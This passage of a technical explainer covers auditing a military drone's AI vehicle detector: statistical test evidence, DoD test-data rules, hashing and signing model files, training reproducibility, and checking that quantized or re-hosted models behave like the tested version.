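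Another response is to count the contractor's record as evidence. If a development method has succeeded on all n earlier products, and the observer started with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success on the next one at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 92%, which is far short of the near certainty that a one-in-a-billion requirement needs. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. A new set of training photographs would weaken the comparison further.

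Engineers can also run two separately built systems and rely on at least one being right. This helps less than multiplying their error rates would suggest, because some inputs are hard for both. Suppose 10% of vehicles are well hidden, and each of two detectors misses half of those and none of the rest, so each misses 5% of all vehicles. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same vehicle 0.25% of the time. Because all the misses fall among the hidden vehicles, both miss 2.5% of vehicles, ten times as many, even if their misses are independent within that group.

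Some engineers go further and reject numerical targets for software altogether, relying on good development practice instead. Others cite the 1993 argument to defend DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, which took the same approach. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both groups. They don't dispute that good practice is worthwhile, but they find little hard evidence of how often it succeeds, and they see no way to compare two sets of practices without estimating probabilities. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

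Littlewood and Strigini do see a use for good practice and proofs as evidence about the probability that a program contains no faults, which they call the probability of perfection. Such evidence could help with the drone's position code, which might be free of faults, but not with the detection rate, because the detector is known to miss vehicles.

They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, although other writers often credit them with one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can pay for. When testing cannot show that a requirement is met, they suggest that the authorities could openly accept a less demanding one, at least at first, as a political decision about acceptable risk. For the ambulances, a program office might require at most one error in 1,000 encounters, which takes about 3,000 encounters to show, and let commanders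 decide whether that is good enough for the mission.

An ordinary series of test flights can still show whether the 90% requirement is met. The problem arises with rare, serious mistakes, which are often the ones that matter most to the people approving a weapon.

### The Pentagon's rules for test data

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024, contains procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and for live fire tests, which examine survivability and lethality. It focuses on supervised learning, the kind of training that produced the drone's detector. It excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), generative AI and other advanced types until test procedures for them mature. A program that adds a language model to summarize the drone's findings would therefore need testing rules from another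 source.

The manual divides a model's data into four sets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Do the developers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Train the model. Testers may not use it to evaluate operational performance | Yes |
| Validation | Check how well the model is learning and adjust the training settings | Yes |
| Test | Assess the finished model's capabilities and limitations | Yes, they share it with the testers |
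| Independent test | Evaluate the model's performance in operational use | No |

The independent test set may not contain any item from the other three sets. It has to represent operational use and allow for erroneous inputs, and it should include examples unlike the training data to show how the model performs when conditions change. The set can contain real items, synthetic items or both. The program manager appoints a trusted agent who helps the test organizations maintain the data and withhold it from the developers. The Department of Defense expects the set to grow over time.

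These rules deal well with engineers who tune a model to its test, and they also matter for a functional audit that draws on early operational results. However, the manual doesn't set a sample size or a confidence level, so one program could follow it and use 30 independent vehicles while another uses 3,000.

The rule that the training and test sets can't share items doesn't prevent correlated data between them. Two frames taken half a second apart are different items, so a contractor could put one in the training set and the other in the test set without breaking the rule. To keep the sets independent, the testers would have to divide the data by flight or location.

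Unfamiliar examples also complicate the audit. If a fifth of the vehicles in the independent set appear at dusk, the overall score no longer estimates the daylight detection rate in the specification. The dusk results are useful to the soldiers who will fly the drone, but the auditor should leave them out when judging the 90% requirement. Synthetic pictures need a separate score for the same reason.

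The manual also allows for repeating the training and its checks until the model reaches the required figures, as most teams do. This repetition makes the record of earlier attempts more important. The Department of Defense wants testers to help the program manager write the necessary access into contracts. That access should cover the developer's configuration management network, datasets, trained weights and training settings, in enough detail to evaluate the developer's own results.

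The rules may change soon. In July 2026, the *DoW Manuals & Publications* list on the website of the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, still showed the December 2024 version of the manual, unchanged. But the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which wrote the manual, plans to "reexamine and overhaul T&E policy, guidance, and manuals", according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The office also wants to keep rigorous statistical analysis and to involve testers early enough to help write testable requirements. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already called for updated policies.

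The process that produces military requirements also changed in January 2026, when the Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced JCIDS, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. The requirements advice in the Department's 2025 guidebook for AI testers is based on JCIDS, but the guidebook's warnings about vague comparisons with humans apply under either process.

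### A sample finding for the drone

Suppose the contractor submits the 3,000-frame test as evidence for the 90% requirement. The flight logs show that 27 of the 30 passes were over open ground. Scores for individual passes range from 45% to 100%. According to the test report, the contractor ran six versions of the detector on the same frames and is delivering the best one. A functional auditor could write this finding.

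| Entry | Finding |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Find at least 90% of vehicles in the stated daylight conditions, shown with 95% confidence |
| Evidence | Contractor's test report, flight logs and results for each pass: 2,760 detections in 3,000 frames (92%) |
| Sample size | The frames come from 30 passes, and results within a pass are strongly correlated. They are worth about 59 independent trials, which support a rate of only 83% to 86% |
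| Coverage | Three passes over lightly wooded ground are too few to judge performance there |
| Selection | The contractor chose the delivered version by its score on these frames, so the 92% is probably too high |
| Conclusion | Requirement not verified. The evidence does not show that the detector fails it |
| Action for the contractor | Choose one version and test it on 180 new passes, each over a different vehicle in a different place, with both kinds of ground and all altitude bands represented. The detector passes if it misses no more than 11 vehicles. Government testers hold the data until the test |
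| Action for the program office | The specification has no limit on false marks and no minimum for each kind of ground. Decide whether to add them through an engineering change proposal |

The existing contract covers the new test because the specification already calls for 95% confidence. Adding the missing limits would probably cost the government money. A minimum of 80% in each of the eight combinations of ground and altitude would raise the number of passes from 180 to 480.

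If the detector misses 12 of the 180 vehicles in the new test, the item stays open, even though the detector found 93% of them. The contractor could then improve the detector and test it on fresh data, or the government could accept the detector under a deviation.

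## How do hashes and signatures identify a trained model?

The result of the 180-pass test applies only to the version of the detector that flew in it, so the physical audit has to establish which version is on the delivered drone. The contractor had already tested six versions, and their weights files may all be the same size. The auditor can identify the version using a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file's contents. If any bit of the file changes, the hash almost certainly changes too.

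SHA-256, a common hash algorithm, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value, which engineers usually write as 64 characters. About 10^77 values are possible. If one weight changes from −0.0382 to −0.0383, roughly half of the 256 bits change. The auditor will notice the difference but cannot tell from the new hash whether one weight changed or all of them.

### Auditing the files

The contractor starts by listing every file that affects what the detector does, which includes more than the weights.

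| File | What an unnoticed change could do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Change which vehicles the detector finds |
| Architecture code | Change the arithmetic that uses the weights |
| Settings | Raise the score threshold, so that the drone discards more correct detections |
| List of vehicle types | Label trucks as tanks, if two names change places |
| Conventional software | Feed in camera frames at the wrong size |

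The contractor then computes a hash of each file, lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. One signature covers the whole manifest and is stored in a separate file, so signing does not alter the model. The chip maker NVIDIA has signed every model in its public catalog this way since March 2025.

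At the audit, the government's team copies the files from the drone's storage, recomputes each hash and compares it with the manifest. Every hash has to match. The team should also look for files that the manifest doesn't list, because the drone might load a second weights file that nobody approved. The team should compute the hashes on its own computer, since tampered software on the drone could display the expected values.

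### What a signature adds

A hash is useful only if the auditor has a trusted value to compare it with. Someone who replaced the weights on the drone could also replace the manifest with one that lists the new hash. A digital signature on the manifest lets the auditor detect this. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and gives out a matching public key. Software computes the signature from the manifest and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. Without the private key, an attacker can't produce a valid signature for an altered manifest.

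A valid signature shows who signed the manifest, but the contractor may have signed all six versions of the detector with the same key. The auditor therefore also has to compare the manifest with the one in the product baseline. Guidance from Australia's national cyber security center, released jointly with the US National Security Agency and six other agencies, recommends keeping a registry of the model versions that an organization has verified, tested and approved (ASD's ACSC, 2025). A program office could go further by signing the approved manifest itself and configuring the drone to load only detectors with that signature.

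CoSAI, a coalition whose members include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, advises developers in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) to sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its release. It also considers a second signature at release worthwhile. It advises users to verify the signature when they receive the model and ideally again just before they load it. The drone could verify the signature each time it starts, as hashing its 100-megabyte weights file takes about a second on an ordinary computer.

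### Keys on disconnected networks

Anyone who steals the contractor's private key can sign a forged detector in the contractor's name. The open-source project Sigstore reduces this risk by replacing long-lived keys with certificates that soon expire. An engineer logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate and signs the model. Sigstore records each signature in a public log whose entries nobody can delete, so the contractor can watch for signatures it didn't make.

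According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the guide to its signing tool, developers log in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft. An engineer on a classified network can't reach those services, and a military program may not want a public record of each new version. The tool also works with a private Sigstore server, certificates that an organization issues itself, or keys held in a hardware device. A well-designed device signs internally and never releases the private key, so copying the engineer's hard disk doesn't expose it.

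An auditor can check a signature in a hangar with no network, using only the files, the signed manifest and the public key. The key has to reach the auditor separately from the drone, because an attacker who supplies both could sign altered files with their own key and the signature would pass the check.

Withdrawing a stolen key is harder when equipment is offline. Suppose a thief copies the contractor's key in March, and the unit next updates its drones' list of withdrawn keys in June. Until then, the drones would accept a forged detector signed with that key. If the drones also required the program office's signature, the thief would need both keys.

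*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, advises organizations to use their existing signing tools and key management. Neither this document nor the OpenSSF announcement gives procedures for classified networks, where a program would presumably sign a model the same way it signs other software.

### What a matching hash establishes

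A program office wants to know whether a vehicle detector is the approved file, whether it came from the recorded training run, and whether it finds 90% of vehicles. CoSAI similarly distinguishes claims about a model's integrity, provenance and properties. A matching hash supports only the claim that the detector is the approved file.

The contractor that mistakenly trained on the uncorrected dataset would hash the resulting weights, deliver them and pass the check, as would the contractor whose detector misses every fuel tanker. Deliberate tampering can also escape the check if it happens before the weights are hashed. ASD's ACSC gives a similar caution about datasets, whose hashes don't reveal changes made before publication.

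CoSAI suggests that developers attach claims such as benchmark results to a signed model. The signature shows who reported a score and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't make the score better evidence. If the contractor signed its 92% score, the 3,000 frames behind it would still come from only 30 passes.

The detector's hash helps with the behavioral claim if the testers record it in their report, because an auditor can then confirm that the contractor delivered the version they tested. CoSAI mentions that software can hash the manifest to produce a single root hash for the whole set of files. The testers then need to copy only one value into the report.

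A hash can also change when the detector's behavior doesn't. Suppose an engineer opens the weights file and saves it again with a newer program, which writes its own version number at the top. All 25 million weights are the same, but the hash is different. Converting the file to another format without changing any weights also changes the hash, and so does swapping two neurons.

Sigstore's tool hashes whole files or sections of files, so it can report a mismatch even when the weights are the same. Hashing each array of weights separately would avoid many of these false alarms, but version 1.1.1 doesn't support it. An auditor who finds a mismatch should record it as an open item. The contractor can reinstall the approved file, or engineers can load both files and check that every weight is equal. If the weights differ, the contractor has delivered a different model and has to submit it as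 a change.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists a product's components, as a parts list does for hardware. CISA names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two widely used formats, and both have fields for trained models. In SPDX, the *hyperparameter* field records settings such as the learning rate, and *informationAboutTraining* describes the training data and methods in text. In CycloneDX, a developer can list the model and each dataset as separate components and attach a model card to the model, according to *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for a tool that checks these files.

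An auditor can see from these entries what the contractor claims about the training. But the SPDX training field accepts any text, and nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a summary of the format, shows it as optional. A contractor could write "trained on corrected dataset, version 7" in good faith and be wrong.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what a bill of materials for AI should contain. The list includes a hash of the model, for example of its weights file, and a hash of each dataset. The group suggests a link to documentation for the training itself.

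CISA's July 2026 guidance covers all software and adds no fields for AI. It calls for a hash of each executable component but lets authors leave out files that aren't code. A contractor could reasonably treat a weights file as data and omit the most important part of the detector, so a program office should name the weights file in the contract. CISA also wants authors to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. That distinction would help if the contractor started from another company's model and never saw its training data.

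*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defense policy law, ordered the Pentagon to create a department-wide security policy for AI within 180 days of December 18, 2025. The policy must address model tampering and set auditing standards, but the section doesn't mention hashes or signatures. Another section calls for a security framework for the AI that the department buys. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the department must add that framework to its procurement regulations and its cybersecurity certification program for contractors. Until those rules require signed models, a program has to request them in each contract.

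### Why training gives different weights each time

With conventional software, an auditor can check where a program came from by rebuilding it. If engineers have set up the build carefully, the same source code and tools produce an identical file with an identical hash. ASD's ACSC recommends this approach for models too, with developers supplying the components and instructions users need to build the model and check its hash. Training makes an identical hash much harder to achieve.

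Some of the variation is intentional, such as the random starting weights and the shuffling of the photographs, and engineers can reproduce it by fixing the random seeds. The rest comes from rounding, which depends on the order in which numbers are added. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of threads, which may finish in a different order each time.

Each training cycle starts from the weights the previous cycle produced, so these differences can build up. If two runs differ by one part in ten million in some weight, and the gap grows by 0.1% per cycle, it would be as large as the weight itself after about 16,000 of the drone's 94,000 cycles.

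*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that researchers trained a small network 1,000 times, with ten passes through the data each time, and got 1,000 different sets of weights. An auditor comparing hashes would have concluded that no two runs matched.

The differences can also affect performance. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained image classifiers repeatedly and measured the spread in test accuracy. The standard deviation was 0.027 with different seeds and 0.02 with fixed seeds, so fixing the seeds removed only about a quarter of the spread.

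Engineers can force a GPU to do its operations in a fixed order, though this usually slows it down somewhat. However, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) points out that these controls don't work across different types of GPU, which divide up the sums differently. Two models trained on different types can have similar accuracy and still make very different predictions. For example, if two detectors each find 93% of vehicles and their misses are unrelated, they disagree on about 13% of vehicles.

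### Showing which training run produced the weights

Rerunning the training gives the strongest evidence when it works. If government engineers use the recorded data, script and settings and get a file with the same hash, they don't have to take the contractor's word for where the weights came from. The rerun takes about as much computing as the original training. That is practical for the drone, because 94,000 cycles at five per second take a little over five hours. For a large language model, the cost of the computing could rule out a rerun.

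The government also needs the same type of GPU and the right to use the photographs. That type of GPU may be hard to find ten years later, so the program office should arrange the rerun before it accepts the detector. If the detector started from another company's weights, the rerun covers only the contractor's part of the training.

When the hashes don't match, the rerun is much weaker evidence. The engineers can compare test scores, but a detector trained on the uncorrected dataset might also score 93%. They could train several models on each dataset and see which group the delivered one resembles, but this would take several times as much computing and wouldn't give a definite answer.

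A signed build record links a model's weights to the data and script used to train them, and making one takes little computation. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a security framework for software supply chains, explains that an attestation is a signed statement about a file, whereas an ordinary signature covers only the file or its hash. For the detector, the training server would record the hashes of the dataset, script, settings and finished weights, then sign the record with a key that the engineers can't use. If 30,000 photographs take up 150 gigabytes, hashing them at 500 megabytes per second takes five minutes.

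This record would contain the hash of the uncorrected photographs, so an auditor could detect the contractor's mistake by comparing that hash with the approved dataset's. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, the developer ralphbean treats the model signature, the build record and the bill of materials as separate signed statements. The auditor should check that all three contain the same model hash.

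The auditor still has to trust the server and whoever controls it. CoSAI argues that an attacker has to compromise both the training system and the system that manages the keys to go unnoticed. That protects against outsiders and a single dishonest engineer, but not against a contractor that runs both systems and wants to deceive the government, unless the government controls the signing key or observes the training.

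*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) also proposed using records from the training run as proof of training. The developer saves the weights at intervals and records the data used in between. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from one saved set of weights to the next, and checks that the results are close to the saved weights. If the drone's contractor saved the weights every 1,000 cycles, it would store 94 sets, or about 9.4 gigabytes. A verifier who repeated five intervals would redo about 5% of the training.

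The 2021 paper concluded that forging such a proof takes at least as much work as training. Later researchers disproved this by forging proofs with less work, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). The verifier must accept small differences caused by rounding, and a forger can exploit that tolerance. A 2023 proposal fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, and tests whether the model has memorized the data it supposedly saw. Its developers tested it against only one attack at a time.

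The drone's program office would do best to require a signed build record for every version and to rerun the training once, for the version it intends to accept. Proofs of learning aren't yet reliable enough to use against a supplier who might cheat.

### What the audit report should certify

If an audit report says only "model verified", a commander may assume that the detector works. The report should state separately what the audit established about the file, its training and its behavior.

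| Question | Entry in the physical audit report |
|---|---|
| Are the listed files on the drones? | Certified for 39 drones. Every hash matches the manifest, and there are no unlisted model files |
| Is this the approved version? | Certified for the same 39. The manifest matches the product baseline, and the signatures of the contractor and the program office are valid |
| Is this the version that the contractor tested? | Certified for the same 39. The test report contains the same root hash |
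| Did it come from the recorded training run? | Supported by the contractor's signed build record, which lists the hash of the corrected dataset. A government rerun on the same type of GPU gave different weights, so the audit doesn't certify the origin |
| Does it find 90% of vehicles? | Outside this audit. See the functional audit report |
| Open item | Drone 17 has a weights file with a different hash. Engineers found all 25 million weights equal. The contractor will reinstall the approved file |

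Auditors who take hardware apart usually examine one item, but they can hash the files on all 40 drones in an afternoon. The unit's mechanics can repeat the check after repairs. If they replace a broken memory board with one from an older drone, the hashes will show that the detector on the replacement board is out of date.

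## Does the approved model behave the same once installed?

A matching hash confirms that a drone holds the approved file, but the drone's decisions also depend on the processor and software that run the model. The installed file also often differs from the one that training produced, because contractors usually convert a model before installing it on a small onboard computer, which has less memory and computing power than a training server.

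If the 180 test passes were flown with the converted detector on the same hardware as the delivered drones, the result already reflects any effects of the conversion. But contractors do much of their testing on workstations with recorded images, and a drone may get a new processor years after its flight tests. In both cases, the auditor needs evidence that the installed model behaves like the tested one.

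### From the training server to the drone

Engineers first export the model by writing its architecture and weights in a format the drone's software can read. A compiler then translates it into instructions for the drone's processor, often merging several operations into one. To save memory, engineers may store the weights at lower precision (quantization). Using one byte per weight instead of four shrinks the detector's file from 100 megabytes to 25. They may also remove weights that seem to contribute little (pruning). They also write the software that prepares each camera frame for the model (preprocessing) and set the score above which the drone marks a vehicle.

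| Step | Hash of the weights file | Possible effect on behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Export with the same weights | Changes | None, if the new software performs every operation the same way |
| Quantization | Changes | Shifts scores, mostly by small amounts |
| Pruning | Changes | Alters any output that relied on the removed weights |
| Compilation | Stays the same, but the compiler writes a new file | Changes the rounding, and occasionally much more |
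| New processor, driver or math library | Stays the same | Changes the rounding, and occasionally much more |
| New preprocessing | Stays the same | Can alter any decision |
| New score threshold | Stays the same | Adds or drops every detection that scores between the old and new thresholds |

Steps that don't change the weights file can have the largest effects. If an update swaps the red and blue values of every pixel, the detector receives colors that were not in its training data. The review *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites research in which devices that processed camera images differently also produced different predictions.

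### Rounding and the order of addition

In the double-precision arithmetic that most programming languages use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6, because the computer rounds after each addition. The same rounding makes training runs diverge. A workstation and a drone can add up a neuron's hundreds of products in different orders, so they can get slightly different results from the same model.

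At the precision engineers normally use for training, the differences are tiny. A truck's score of 0.504 might become 0.5040001, which is still above a threshold of 0.50. Lower precision causes larger errors. Suppose the detector's last step computes the score from two neurons with outputs of 1.3 and 0.9:

1.3 × 0.234 + 0.9 × 0.222 = 0.504

An 8-bit format can represent only 256 different weights. If they run from −1.28 to 1.27 in steps of 0.01, the two weights become 0.23 and 0.22:

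1.3 × 0.23 + 0.9 × 0.22 = 0.497

The drone no longer marks the truck. The same error would make no difference to a truck that scored 0.9.

Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, measured such effects on 180 text classifiers with fixed weights. At full precision, changing how many texts the computer processed together (the batch size) changed no labels in 226,104 comparisons and moved probabilities by less than 0.00001. In a 16-bit format, the same change moved one probability by 56.7 percentage points. Labels changed mainly where the two leading options were nearly tied.

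A high score does not protect a label in the same way when the input changes. When Kasa and colleagues changed the amount of blank padding in front of a text, the position assigned to every word shifted in some classifiers, and their labels changed even where scores had been high. New preprocessing is therefore a greater concern for the drone than rounding.

### One prompt, 80 answers

Small differences can spread in a language model's output because each word it produces affects the next. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that researchers sent a large model the same prompt 1,000 times. They set it to choose the most probable token every time, which should have made every answer identical, but they got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York"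 and eight as "New York City".

Thinking Machines traced the differing answers to batch size, which varies because a server groups requests from many users. The operations used to run a language model normally add numbers in a fixed order for a given batch size, but that order can change when the batch size does. Many engineers instead blame the unpredictable thread timing that can affect training. The researchers rewrote the operations to add in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new operations took 42 seconds for work that had taken 26.

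The drone's detector processes one frame at a time. A contractor's workstation might process frames in batches of 32 and score some of them slightly differently than the drone does. Some 8-bit software makes this worse by recalculating its rounding steps for each batch, so one frame can affect another's result. Kasa and colleagues removed that effect by fixing the steps in advance.

### Changed decisions behind a stable score

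A converted model, like a retrained one, can keep its accuracy while many individual decisions change. Researchers therefore also count flips, which *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) defines as inputs for which the compressed model's top choice differs from the original's.

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) compared compressed versions of two models that answer multiple-choice questions. These are the results for the larger model on 31,275 questions.

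| Version | Decisions changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 264 | 126 | 104 | −0.07 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 520 | 241 | 208 | −0.11 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | −0.02 |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | −0.65 |

The first 4-bit version lost only six correct answers overall, but 436 right answers became wrong and 430 wrong answers became right. The other changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

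Some decisions change even without compression. On a smaller set of 2,400 questions, Blagojevich and Sunderland found that restarting the server, switching to other software or changing the batch size changed up to 0.92% of decisions. The 8-bit versions changed 0.88% to 2.12%, and the 4-bit versions 3.50% to 5.79%. An engineer who compares the original and 8-bit models only once could blame compression for changes that a restart would also have caused.

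Packaging steps that seem harmless can also change a model's top choices. *Chinese Decision* (2026) reports that 8-bit compression changed 0.81% to 1.08% of them. Some developers train a small add-on and then merge it into the main weights. Merging shouldn't affect the answers in exact arithmetic, but it alone changed 0.45% to 0.68% of top choices.

The effect also varies between models. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that one 4-bit method changed 6.83% of decisions in a model with 0.6 billion weights and 1.21% in one with 8 billion. The drone's detector is much smaller than either, but all these experiments used language models, so they don't give a flip rate for detectors.

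### The same file on different chips

Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026), in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, ran identical model files on a Mac and on a small Qualcomm board of the kind a drone might carry. The models answered 1,999 text questions about what a drone should do next. One model answered 56 questions differently on the board, with almost no change in accuracy. Another answered 224 differently, about one in nine, and its accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.3%.

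These differences weren't random. When the researchers repeated 20 of the changed questions for each model, the Mac and the board each answered consistently, and every disagreement between them reappeared each time. Because the supporting software also differed, the experiment can't show how much the chips contributed to the disagreements.

*Mind the Gap* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested far more models on larger chips. It used 100,000 artificial models, randomly assembled from pieces of real ones, and compared each chip's outputs with those from an NVIDIA chip. The outputs matched for 99.8% of models on AMD's chip, 99.6% on Intel's, 95% on Huawei's and 86% on Apple's. On the Huawei and Apple chips, about 1.1% of models gave different results after compilation. The causes included rounding and faulty implementations of some operations. A contractor's detector would probably give more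 consistent results, because the artificial models can include operations that few real models use.

### Choosing a tolerance

To check a conversion, engineers run the tested model on a set of reference inputs and record its outputs. They then run the converted model on the drone with the same inputs and compare the outputs. Rounding makes exact agreement unrealistic, so they need a tolerance, which they should set before seeing the results.

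The tolerance should be no smaller than the ordinary variation in scores between correct installations. If correctly installed drones of the same type give scores that differ by up to 0.0004, a tolerance of 0.0001 would reject good installations.

The requirement sets the upper limit on the tolerance. A score can cross the threshold only if the distance between them is initially within the tolerance. Suppose flight tests support a detection rate of at least 91%, one percentage point above the requirement, and the engineers have 2,000 reference photographs that each show one vehicle.

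| Tolerance | Vehicles above the threshold by no more than this | Largest possible loss in detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.05 points |
| 0.01 | 6 | 0.3 points |
| 0.05 | 30 | 1.5 points |

A tolerance of 0.01 is strict enough here, but 0.05 is too loose. If the detector instead chose between labels such as "truck" and "tank", the engineers would need twice the margin, because the highest score could fall by the tolerance while the second-highest rose by the same amount. Kasa and colleagues prove a general version of this rule.

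Box positions need their own tolerance because, at 600 meters, a three-pixel shift uses more than 3 of the 10 meters the specification allows.

For outputs that vary widely in size, Wen and colleagues used a rule from the test suites of two common machine learning libraries. Two outputs agree if they differ by at most 0.0005 plus 0.0001 times the size of the reference output. That allows a difference of 0.00055 for an output of 0.5, and 0.1005 for an output of 1,000.

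Michelson and colleagues set a tolerance of 0.001 for how far one converted model's probabilities could differ from the original's, then tested it on ten questions. The converted model made the same choice as the original on all ten, but its probabilities exceeded the tolerance on two, differing by as much as 0.00207. The researchers recorded a failure instead of loosening the tolerance, and did not run the model on the board.

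Another model passed its publisher's conversion test, which allowed differences of up to 0.05. On 100 other questions, Michelson and colleagues found differences of more than 0.01 in 32 cases, and one probability shifted by 0.17. The publisher's tolerance was loose, and its test questions did not include a case as bad as this one.

### What a reference set can miss

A small test set easily misses occasional flips. For the model that changed 56 of its 1,999 answers, a test of ten randomly chosen questions would have found no change about three times in four. By the rule of three, a test needs about 300 independent photographs without a flip to show that the flip rate is below 1%.

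The choice of photographs also matters. In the smaller of Blagojevich and Sunderland's models, the 16% of questions with a top probability below 0.7 accounted for at least 86% of each compressed version's flips. A reference set of only clear truck pictures would therefore miss most of the changes. Engineers should include many vehicles that score close to the threshold, but count their flips separately, since they exaggerate the overall flip rate. Clear pictures still belong in the set, because the 4-bit versions also changed a few decisions that the original model had made with over 90% confidence.

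Pruning can cause a fault that only certain inputs reveal. The two-neuron network used earlier to compare weights files computes 2·relu(x) − relu(x − 1). If an engineer removes the second neuron, the output stays correct for every x up to 1, but at x = 2 it is 4 instead of 3. Reference inputs between 0 and 1 would miss this fault. Similarly, a reference set with no fuel tankers can't reveal whether pruning has changed the model's output on them.

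The comparison also misses errors that occur before the reference pictures enter the process. If engineers load pictures already shrunk to 640 pixels, they won't test the software that shrinks camera frames on the drone. Loading raw camera frames tests more of the process, but only a flight tests the camera itself.

A model can also run more slowly once installed. Michelson and colleagues found that the board took 12 to 17 times as long as the Mac to produce an output. From 200 meters up, a camera with a 60-degree field of view covers about 230 meters of ground, so a drone flying at 20 meters per second keeps a vehicle in view for about 11.5 seconds. At a tenth of a second per frame, the detector has about 115 chances to find the vehicle. If each frame takes 12 times as long, the detector has only about ten, even if every output matches its reference.

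The recorded outputs show what the tested model did, which may have been wrong. If the detector relied on shadows before conversion, a faithful conversion preserves that fault.

### Retesting on the drone's hardware

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by measuring the installed detector's performance directly. If they run the same labeled photographs on the workstation and on the drone, they need to consider only the vehicles that one version found and the other missed. With 95% confidence, the net number of vehicles lost is below roughly

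(lost − gained) + 1.645 × √(lost + gained)

If the installed version loses 20 vehicles and gains 14 across 2,000 independent photographs, the limit is 6 + 9.6, or about 16 vehicles. That is 0.8 percentage points, which is within the one-point margin.

The same formula shows why "no significant difference" is weak evidence of equivalence. The model that changed 224 answers on the board lost 79 correct ones and gained 59. Michelson and colleagues rightly say that chance could explain this net loss. But the upper limit on the net loss is about 39 answers out of 2,000, so the data don't rule out a drop in accuracy of nearly two percentage points.

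Losses and gains that cancel out overall may not cancel out within each type of terrain, so the auditor should ask for both figures for each type.

### Auditing the whole stack as one item

Since the weights file alone doesn't determine the detector's behavior, the program office can define the configuration item as the whole inference stack, everything that turns a camera frame into a mark on the operator's screen. Its baseline would list the converted model, compiler settings, runtime software, math libraries, drivers, processor type, preprocessing and thresholds. Agogino and colleagues similarly treat the processing before and after a model as part of the component, and ask for performance evidence for both the trained model and its executable version.

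Getting identical results from a model can require strict control of the hardware and software it runs on. *EigenAI* (2026) lists the processor, the math libraries and the software that runs the model as separate sources of variation, and calls for a single processor architecture.

A list of installed software may still not show which implementation of an operation runs. Blagojevich and Sunderland used a library that silently chose among three implementations of the same operation, depending on which other packages were present. Switching between two of them changed 10 of 2,400 decisions in one model and 14 in the other. Wen and colleagues found that some chips pass unsupported operations to the main processor without warning. The drone should therefore log which implementation ran, and the auditor should compare the log with the baseline.

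Treating the stack as one item means even a security update to a driver changes the baseline. But repeating the reference comparison on 2,000 photographs takes less than four minutes, at a tenth of a second per photograph.

### European and American rules on conversion

EASA's concept paper asks developers to show that no conversion degrades the model's behavior. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the aircraft's hardware and software must also stay consistent with the environment the developer validated. If they change, the developer must work out which parts of the approval need new evidence, because the earlier certification doesn't carry over automatically. None of this is binding yet, but EASA has made the concept paper the basis for its formal rulemaking.

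The Pentagon's manual on operational testing is less demanding about conversion. It requires evaluators to consider the "potential effects of AI model compression or conversion" when a model moves between platforms, but it doesn't require the developer to show that the change did no harm, and it sets no tolerance. It does require testers to verify the model's behavior by running operational test cases in the setting where the system will be used. Those tests can expose a bad conversion even if nobody compared the converted model with the original.

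The European wording does not define "degrade." One contractor could take it to mean that the installed model must detect every vehicle the approved model detected, while another could accept any number of flips as long as the total does not fall. A US program office could avoid this dispute by writing limits into the contract, such as a net loss of at most one percentage point overall and three points on each kind of ground, measured on the drone's own processor.

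## How should a control board judge a retrained model?

Suppose the contractor adds 6,000 photographs of fuel tankers and overcast days to the drone's training data, retrains the detector, and asks to install the new version on all 40 drones. The control board has to decide whether the new version should replace one that has already passed its audits. For a new bracket or circuit card, the board would start by asking which parts the change affects, but retraining can change all 25 million of the detector's weights at once.

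### Major and minor changes

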